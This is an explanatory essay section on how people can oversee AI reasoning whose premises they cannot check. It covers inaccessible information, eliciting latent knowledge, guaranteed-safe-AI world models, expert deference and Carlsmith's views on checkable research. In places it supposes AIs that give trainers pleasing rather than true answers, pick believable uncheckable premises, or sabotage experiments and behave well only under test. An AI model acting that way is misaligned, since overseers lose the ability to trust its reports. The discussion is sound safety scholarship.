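Alpöge does not fully understand his own proof. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes him as saying he presented a complete argument before he had "mastered a massive neighbourhood around its mathematics". IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that he acknowledged a limited command of some of the tools the proof uses. Mathematicians can therefore be very confident that the hypothesis is true even though hardly anybody can explain why.

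DeMillo, Lipton and Perlis objected that nobody would come to believe formal proofs, because nobody could read them. The Riemann proof counts against that prediction, since the people who certified it were confident without having read its 17 million lines. The objection still holds for understanding, which Liu treats as a separate stage of research from verification and describes as knowing why a proof works, which idea is essential and how it connects to other results. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, has begun explaining the proof by publishing a draft on Alpöge's methods.

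Many mathematicians care more about those methods than about the verdict. In an October lecture, Terence Tao described open problems as lighthouses that guide exploration, and argued that mathematicians can learn more from failed attempts and partial progress than from the final solution. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile said that a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis would complete a dictionary between branches of mathematics, but only if people understood it.

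An overseer who only has to make one decision may not need that understanding. If the manager has checked the hypotheses, definitions and conclusion, and trusts the kernels, they can withhold the $40,000 without knowing how the ten thousand steps fit together.

Understanding why a conclusion holds becomes more useful when the question changes, because a kernel's verdict covers only one statement. Suppose the supplier finds another ten crates that the ledger missed. A manager who knows that the count was fifteen short can see that the payment is still not due, while one who has only the verdict needs a new proof and has to check the new formal statement before relying on that proof.

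Reading a proof also used to protect people from misformalisation. Kallel and El Louadi point out that anyone who follows an argument line by line has to understand the objects in it and so tends to notice when the statement makes no sense. A manager working through the derivation would probably stop at a step that treated 500 crates as too few. Once a kernel checks the steps, the manager has to look for that mistake in the statement itself.

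## When the premises lie beyond the overseer's competence

In the third version of the payment dispute, the contract excludes only factory defects, so whether the builder owes the $40,000 depends on why the returned bolts cracked. If hydrogen from the plating cracked them, as the AI claims, the 35 returned crates don't count, the total is 485 and the payment is not due. If damp in the builder's shed cracked them, all 520 crates count and the payment is due.

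Suppose the manager thinks the hydrogen claim is 60% likely to be true and is certain of every other premise. Suppose also that each of the other eleven lines has a 0.5% chance of containing an error the manager has missed. By the bound on uncertainty, the conclusion is at least 54.5% likely to be true. If a proof checker confirms all the steps, this minimum rises to 60%. Further checking of the steps can't raise the probability above 60%, because the conclusion is false whenever the hydrogen claim is false.

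The manager can't learn what cracked the bolts by checking the steps, because the result would be the same whatever the cause. To identify the cause, the manager needs evidence that would probably look different if damp were to blame, such as the surface of the cracks under a microscope.

A metallurgist can judge this premise by examining the cracks, even though the manager can't. An AI may also rely on premises that nobody can judge.

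### What an AI may know that people cannot check

Paul Christiano calls such knowledge inaccessible information. He describes two ways people can get at what an AI has learned. They can check a claim directly, using other things they can already check. For example, anyone can check a prediction of what Alice will say by listening to her. People may also get correct answers they never check through what Christiano calls transfer, when the simplest model that answers the checkable questions happens to answer some others too. For example, an AI that learns to predict the next day might do it with a simulation that also works for the next year. Christiano considers transfer unreliable and doesn't know whether it extends to long-term predictions. Information is inaccessible if people can't get it through any combination of checking and transfer.

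The table gives some of his examples.

| People can check | They would rather know |
|---|---|
| What Alice will say | What Alice is thinking |
| What a financial statement shows | How much money they really have |
| Whether a machine will break tomorrow | Whether a part has damage that is hard to see |
| What appears on a computer screen | Whether someone has broken into the computer |
| Whether an argument is convincing | Whether the argument is correct |

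A reader who already holds a derivation's premises can check whether it is correct. But if they can't assess one of the premises, they can confirm only that the argument is valid and that they find it convincing.

AIs pick up inaccessible knowledge because it helps them predict things that people can check. Suppose an AI learns to predict the supplier's delivery dates, partly by estimating how close the supplier is to bankruptcy. The manager can check the dates but can't see the supplier's books. If the manager asks why the AI expects the supplier to fail, it may have no better answer than a person with a hunch. It has combined thousands of small patterns, and predictions based on them have been right before.

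Developers could try to train the AI to report what it has learned, but they can score its answers only on what they can check, such as whether an answer is plausible and agrees with the AI's other answers. Christiano's main worry is that the AI will learn to give whatever answers its trainers will rate highly. Those answers are usually true when the trainers can check them, but otherwise they only need to be believable. An honest AI would score no better, and it would score worse whenever the truth looked slightly wrong to its trainers. Honesty may also be harder to learn, because the AI can already predict what people will say but needs extra machinery to put its internal representations into words.

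An AI that had learned to please could still give the manager a valid derivation by choosing a premise that the manager was likely to accept but could not check, and reasoning correctly from it.

Christiano sees some possible solutions. One is that honesty might take slightly less computation, because an AI that aims to please has to work out the truth and then decide what to say. He calls his argument informal and thinks there is a reasonable chance that someone will find a gap in it.

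Inaccessible knowledge would matter much less if people could justify most interesting conclusions by deduction. Christiano doubts that they can in the long run, although he is unsure how bad the problem will be or how soon it will appear. He imagines a company that makes every decision by testing which option improves some easily measured number. It would use up everything it couldn't measure, including its customers' goodwill and the quality of its code, and its competitors would overtake it. Deduction can go further than this thought experiment may suggest, since the Riemann proof needs only the standard axioms, but nobody can derive from axioms or a contract whether a supplier will survive the winter.

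### Whether the diamond is in the vault

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) study this problem with an imaginary vault that holds a diamond. An AI controls the vault's security equipment. It considers many sequences of actions, predicts what the camera would show after each, and carries out one whose predicted video looks good to people. Most of these sequences are too complicated for a person to follow. In some, a thief swaps the diamond for a fake or tampers with the camera, and the video still looks perfect.

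To predict that video correctly, the AI must have represented the swap in some way. Christiano and his coauthors therefore consider adding a "reporter", a part of the system that answers questions using the AI's internal calculations. People would train it on simple cases where they were sure what had happened. Two very different reporters could get all of those cases right. A direct translator would report where the diamond is according to the AI's model of the world, while a human simulator would report what it predicts a person watching the video would believe.

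The two reporters give different answers only when the video would fool a person, and there are no such situations in the training cases. If people make any mistakes in the training cases, the human simulator scores higher than the other reporter because it repeats those mistakes.

To show that the diamond is safe, the AI has to show that its model of the world is right and that, according to the model, the diamond is in the vault. Derivation can establish only the second. In a simple case that Christiano and colleagues describe, the model records what is at every point in space. A short program could search the points inside the vault for the diamond, and people could check every line of its output. They would still have to accept as a premise that the model is right about what is at each point.

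Good predictions of the video give only limited support to that premise, since a real diamond and a perfect fake look the same on camera. Even with an accurate model, someone has to know which part of it represents the diamond. If the derivation instead uses the part that represents the diamond's image on the screen, it can be valid and still give the wrong answer. This is the same kind of mistake as a misformalised contract, but it is harder to find because no person wrote the model's "definitions".

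### Safety proofs that start from a model of the world

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers prove powerful AI systems safe, using three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier proves that the AI meets the specification, provided the world model is right. For a self-driving car, the world model would cover the brakes, the weather and the behaviour of other drivers, and the specification might forbid collisions.

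This proof takes the world model as one of its premises. A small program can check the proof, but somebody has to vouch for the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety each kind would provide if it worked. A black-box simulator learned from data ranks low. Causal models that human experts have fully audited rank higher, and models proved to be sound simplifications of the laws of physics rank higher still. The top level needs no world model, because its specification has to hold in every possible world. Even a perfect theory of physics would leave some premises open. For example, whether a molecule is poisonous also depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from physical laws.

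Uncertainty about the world model makes the guarantee uncertain too. Suppose the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each time step, and someone has proved that the system stays safe for n steps if the model is right. The system then stays safe with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is 0.1%, this is about 90% for 100 steps but only 37% for 1,000. An estimate of ε has to come from observation or from people who know the subject, because the proof doesn't provide one. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes learned models whose errors people can measure, which would make estimates of ε more reliable.

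Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that proofs apply to systems of symbols and not to the physical world. Engineers formally verified the software that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. The proof did not cover the landing itself or even a short circuit in the onboard computer. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and Dickson cites an analysis that attributes roughly 20% of the risk of failure to software. By these figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate from 50% to 40%.

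Dickson also thinks the most serious threats are too complex to model. He says that to predict exactly how a new virus would affect people, researchers would have to simulate a whole human body for years. In 2022, a leading team simulated 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. A simulation also needs data about its starting point, and Google scientists produced 1.4 petabytes when they mapped about a millionth of a human brain.

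Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing tool, makes a more general objection in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He says that someone who proves an AI safe relative to a world model has only moved the problem "around a bit", because they must now convince him that the model matches reality. He would rather they spent the time asking directly what could go wrong and why.

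*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* defends the approach by arguing that a world model doesn't have to be exact. It can specify that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees without predicting the exact value. It can also allow for a range of human behaviour, and the verifier must then prove that the system is safe for every behaviour in that range. Defenders call such a model a sound overapproximation, because it includes everything that could really happen and perhaps things that couldn't.

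A more cautious premise is easier to accept, but it may be too weak to support the conclusion. In the payment dispute, the AI could say that somewhere between none and all of the 35 crates had factory defects, instead of claiming that hydrogen cracked the bolts. The manager can accept the weaker claim without knowing any metallurgy. But it means that between 485 and 520 crates count, so the manager still can't tell whether the total reaches 500. If only 495 crates had arrived, the payment would not be due whatever had cracked the bolts, and the manager could drop the premise about the cause.

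Critics doubt that a cautious model of people could support anything useful. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asked how anyone would produce a sound overapproximation of human psychology, or specify that an AI must not exploit it. Defenders have better answers for narrower tasks. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest building DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens, which doesn't require simulating a human body.

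Defenders also recommend monitoring the system while it runs and switching to a safer backup if the world departs from the model. Another critic, in the discussion of *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, called monitoring an excellent idea but "entirely pointless if you believed that we had a guarantee". This goes too far, because the guarantee holds only if the model is right, and a monitor can catch some cases in which it is wrong. But a monitor can't always catch the error before it does harm, and in the vault it would rely on the same misleading camera.

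Dalrymple and colleagues point out that every plan for making AI safe relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. As an example of better theory making people safer, they note that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and that a deeper understanding of civil engineering later cut the rate to less than 0.4% per decade. Dickson would reply that such models give engineers estimates and not guarantees. Both seem right, because stating an assumption makes it easier to criticise but no more likely to be true.

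Later proposals need premises about the world too. Yoshua Bengio's Scientist AI would form theories about the world without acting on it, and *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) relies partly on semantic and engineering assumptions to argue that it would be accurate. *AI and World Models* (2026) proposes an Engineer AI that would prove its designs safe, and acknowledges that any such proof depends on a world model. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) gives four conditions under which a safety proof covers the system people actually use. Three apply to any mathematical proof. The other, that the formal schema is adequate, needs special care in security because attackers will test it on the real system.

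ARIA, a British public research agency, has funded work on Dalrymple's approach. Nora Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI* that the original aim was to show that advanced AI could be economically useful in safety-critical work under mathematical guarantees. ARIA (2025) cancelled a planned phase of machine-learning research because it expected the leading AI models to gain many of the necessary abilities anyway. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme now concentrates on mathematical tools and cybersecurity. This moves the work to a field where much of the relevant world is software, which is easier to describe exactly, but it doesn't show that world models have failed. In January 2026, Mint's *‘We will be outcompeted’* quoted Dalrymple as saying that the science for assuming advanced AI systems are reliable was "just not likely to materialise in time". He recommended working to control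 and limit the harm instead.

### Testing a premise

An overseer who can't judge a premise can ask the AI to derive it from simpler ones. The AI might argue that the bolts are made of very hard steel, that the supplier plated them without baking them afterwards, and that hard steel often cracks when treated this way. The manager can check the supplier's certificate to confirm that the bolts weren't baked. But the claim that hard steel often cracks after this treatment is a new premise from metallurgy, and deriving it would require further premises.

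Breaking a claim down helps only if it eventually leads to premises the overseer holds. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith doubts that a large team of ordinary online workers could evaluate new research in string theory, even if someone divided the task into many small parts and AIs debated the relevant points for them. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, the human judges had neither the facts nor a source to check, and they remained unreliable after a debate.

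The manager can learn much more from an experiment than from checking the derivation again. They could tighten unused bolts from the same batch in a dry office and wait a week. Suppose there is an 80% chance that at least one bolt would crack if hydrogen were the cause, but only a 5% chance if damp were. If one does crack, the probability of the hydrogen claim rises from 60% to 96%.

The 80% and 5% are premises too, and the manager would probably have to get them from a metallurgist. But they are easier to support than the original claim, because anyone with enough bolts can measure how often they crack in dry air. Experiments don't help when people can't create the right conditions or can't wait for the result. Nobody can rerun last year with a different supplier, and a fifty-year test of a decision ends too late for the person who has to make it.

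The manager could also rely on the AI's track record. If laboratories have checked 200 of its claims about cracked metal and found no errors, the manager can be 95% confident that it gets fewer than 1.5% of such claims wrong. This assumes that the 200 claims are a fair sample of the claims the manager wants to rely on. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that completes a million miles of tests without an accident. If other drivers become more aggressive around such cars, the record no longer shows how safe the car is. They also note that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before release, but users got around its safeguards within a day.

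Yu (2026) reviews 163 works in *Towards Safe World Models* and concludes that predictive accuracy alone can't show that a world model is safe. Errors can also enter when a system evaluates its options, carries out an action or learns from the result.

In Christiano's argument, a direct translator and a human simulator have the same record on every question people can check. The same is true of an honest AI and one that aims to please. The 200 laboratory reports show that the AI is reliable when a laboratory could check its answer. They would also support its hydrogen claim, as long as the AI can't tell which claims the manager will send to a laboratory. They give much less support to a claim that no laboratory can test, because an AI could recognise such a claim and treat it differently.

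### Relying on experts

The manager would probably ask a metallurgist about the bolts. The philosopher John Hardwig argued in 1985 that even experts depend on each other in this way. He described a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have done the whole experiment alone, because it took too long and required too many specialities. Each of them had good reason to believe the result but had to take much of the evidence on trust. Hardwig concluded that it can be more rational to defer to someone who knows than to think for oneself.

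If the manager accepts the metallurgist's word, the hydrogen claim becomes a premise the manager holds, because it no longer rests on the AI's word alone. But the manager still can't judge the claim and is relying on a different premise, that the metallurgist is competent and honest. The supplier's own metallurgist, if it has one, may well blame the damp.

Alvin Goldman asked in 2001 how a novice can choose between two experts who disagree. He discussed five kinds of evidence: the arguments the experts give, how many other experts agree with each, what people who can judge expertise think of them, whether they are biased, and how often they have been right before. A novice often can't judge the content of the arguments but may notice that one expert answers every objection while the other avoids them. This is weak evidence of a person's expertise and even weaker evidence of an AI's, because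 an AI can answer any objection fluently.

Track records are more promising because people who don't understand a prediction can often see whether it comes true. In Goldman's example, few people can calculate when an eclipse will happen, but anyone can look up at the predicted time. The manager could likewise find out how often each metallurgist's predictions about metal parts have been right. This works in fields whose claims eventually have visible results.

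Agreement among experts is weaker evidence if they have copied each other. Suppose the manager again starts out 60% confident that hydrogen is to blame, and each metallurgist is right 80% of the time. If one of them blames hydrogen, the manager's confidence should rise to 86%. If a second independently agrees, it should rise to 96%. If the second has only read the first one's report and always agrees with it, the manager's confidence should stay at 86%. Different AI models may also share mistakes if they have learned from much of the same text.

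Asking an expert also requires that a suitable expert exists. If an AI learned to judge the strength of steel from patterns no metallurgist had noticed, metallurgists would be novices too. People could still compare several AIs' records and look for signs of bias, but no human expert could tell them which AI's reasoning was right.

### Learning the premise with the AI's help

Imitative generalisation is a proposal for how people could use AI to learn what they need to judge an AI's conclusion, rather than trusting it. As Christiano and colleagues describe it, a computer searches for the change to people's picture of the world that lets them make the best predictions. Having people try every possible change would take far too long, so an AI first learns to predict how a person would answer after adopting each one. People then use the best change to answer questions that nobody can check directly.

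Suppose the possible changes are short notes about bolts. One says that damp cracks them, and another says that plated bolts crack unless they are baked after plating. The manager has records of 20 bolts, some cracked and some sound. People given the damp note can only guess whether each bolt cracked, so they give each actual outcome a probability of 50%. People given the baking note give each actual outcome 90%. The records are therefore 1.8²⁰, or about 127,000, times as probable under the baking note as under the damp note. Someone should prefer the baking note unless they originally thought the damp note was more than 127,000 times as plausible.

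The prior is how plausible people judge each note to be before they see the records. Because a person can read the notes and reject an absurd one, the method doesn't depend on a black box the way the bankruptcy prediction does. The manager would have a written general claim about plating that they could use as a premise about the 35 crates. They would still have to trust the AI's predictions of how people would use each note, or check a sample of them.

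Christiano and colleagues consider imitative generalisation even more speculative than debate and similar methods. They also think it could fail even if all its practical problems were solved, because the picture of the world that gives the best predictions might contain nothing that corresponds to a diamond or a thief. People could use that picture to predict the camera's next image but not to tell whether the diamond was still there. Christiano and colleagues call this an ontology mismatch, where an ontology is the set of things that exist in a theory.

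Scientists usually avoid this problem by connecting new concepts to ones they already understand, and AIs could help them do it faster. But understanding may require much more work than prediction. Christiano and colleagues suggest that training an AI to explain why a protein folds as it does could take far more computing power than training one to predict the fold. A company that insisted on explanations might then lose to one that just used the predictions.

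Christiano and colleagues see some hope of solving the problem. Once people have a complete model of the world, they can look inside it, and the right match between its parts and familiar objects might be obvious when they find it. Christiano and colleagues compare this to people receiving the code of the simulation they live in. People might have needed thousands of years to discover its rules, but only a few to find themselves in the code. However, nobody has shown how to recognise the right match reliably, and a human simulator would also produce a match that seems obvious to people.

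### Research that people can check

Carlsmith applies these differences to the plan to have AIs do much of the research on AI safety while people check the results. He supports the plan because people may be too slow to do the work alone. He thinks the results will be easiest to check where people can use experiments or formal methods such as mathematical proof.

In empirical research, an AI's claim usually has consequences that others can test. If an AI claims that a new training method makes models cheat less, other researchers can train a model that way and count how often it cheats. In formal research, they can check a derivation from axioms and definitions they already hold. Carlsmith thinks people have a fairly good record of judging both kinds of work, and that their record is worse where both methods are weak. He mentions theories in physics that make no testable predictions, and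 economics, where researchers often can't run controlled experiments.

He calls work "conceptual research" when people can judge it only by thinking and arguing about it. Examples include philosophy, forecasting the distant future, and some plans for controlling AIs that don't exist yet. People have disagreed about many such questions for centuries. An AI that gives a valid argument about one of them has probably just moved the disagreement to a premise that the reader can't derive from anything everyone accepts or test by experiment.

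Carlsmith's contrast is one of degree. Psychologists have failed to reproduce many published experiments, so being able to test a result offers little protection if nobody does it. A philosopher can also sometimes refute a conceptual argument with a single counterexample that a reader may easily confirm. His point about delegation still holds, because an overseer who suspects an empirical result can at least pay someone to repeat the experiment.

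He also distinguishes judging a piece of work from judging the process that produced it. A reader deciding whether to trust a textbook on string theory can examine its contents or ask who wrote it and how. When people can't examine the contents well enough, they have to rely more on the process. For an AI, this means studying its behaviour and internal workings to find out whether good behaviour on tasks people can check carries over to tasks they can't.

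Carlsmith therefore proposes starting with empirical research and using it to make conceptual research easier to judge. For example, AIs could run many experiments on debate or work out how to read another AI's internal calculations. If researchers could see whether a reporter was looking up whether the diamond was there or predicting what a person would believe, they would have evidence about answers that nobody could check from the outside.

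Carlsmith limits his claim to AIs about as good at research as the best human experts, and first considers AIs that are not deliberately working against people. He thinks evaluating work at that level is much easier than evaluating the work of a far more capable AI. An AI that was working against people could sabotage the experiments or behave well only during tests, so researchers would first need a way to detect or prevent this. Even if the AI does neither, the case that it is safe enough to use is partly conceptual, because someone has to judge what many separate experiments show together. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that people can make that judgement for expert-level AIs without major conceptual advances, but he accepts that they may need them.
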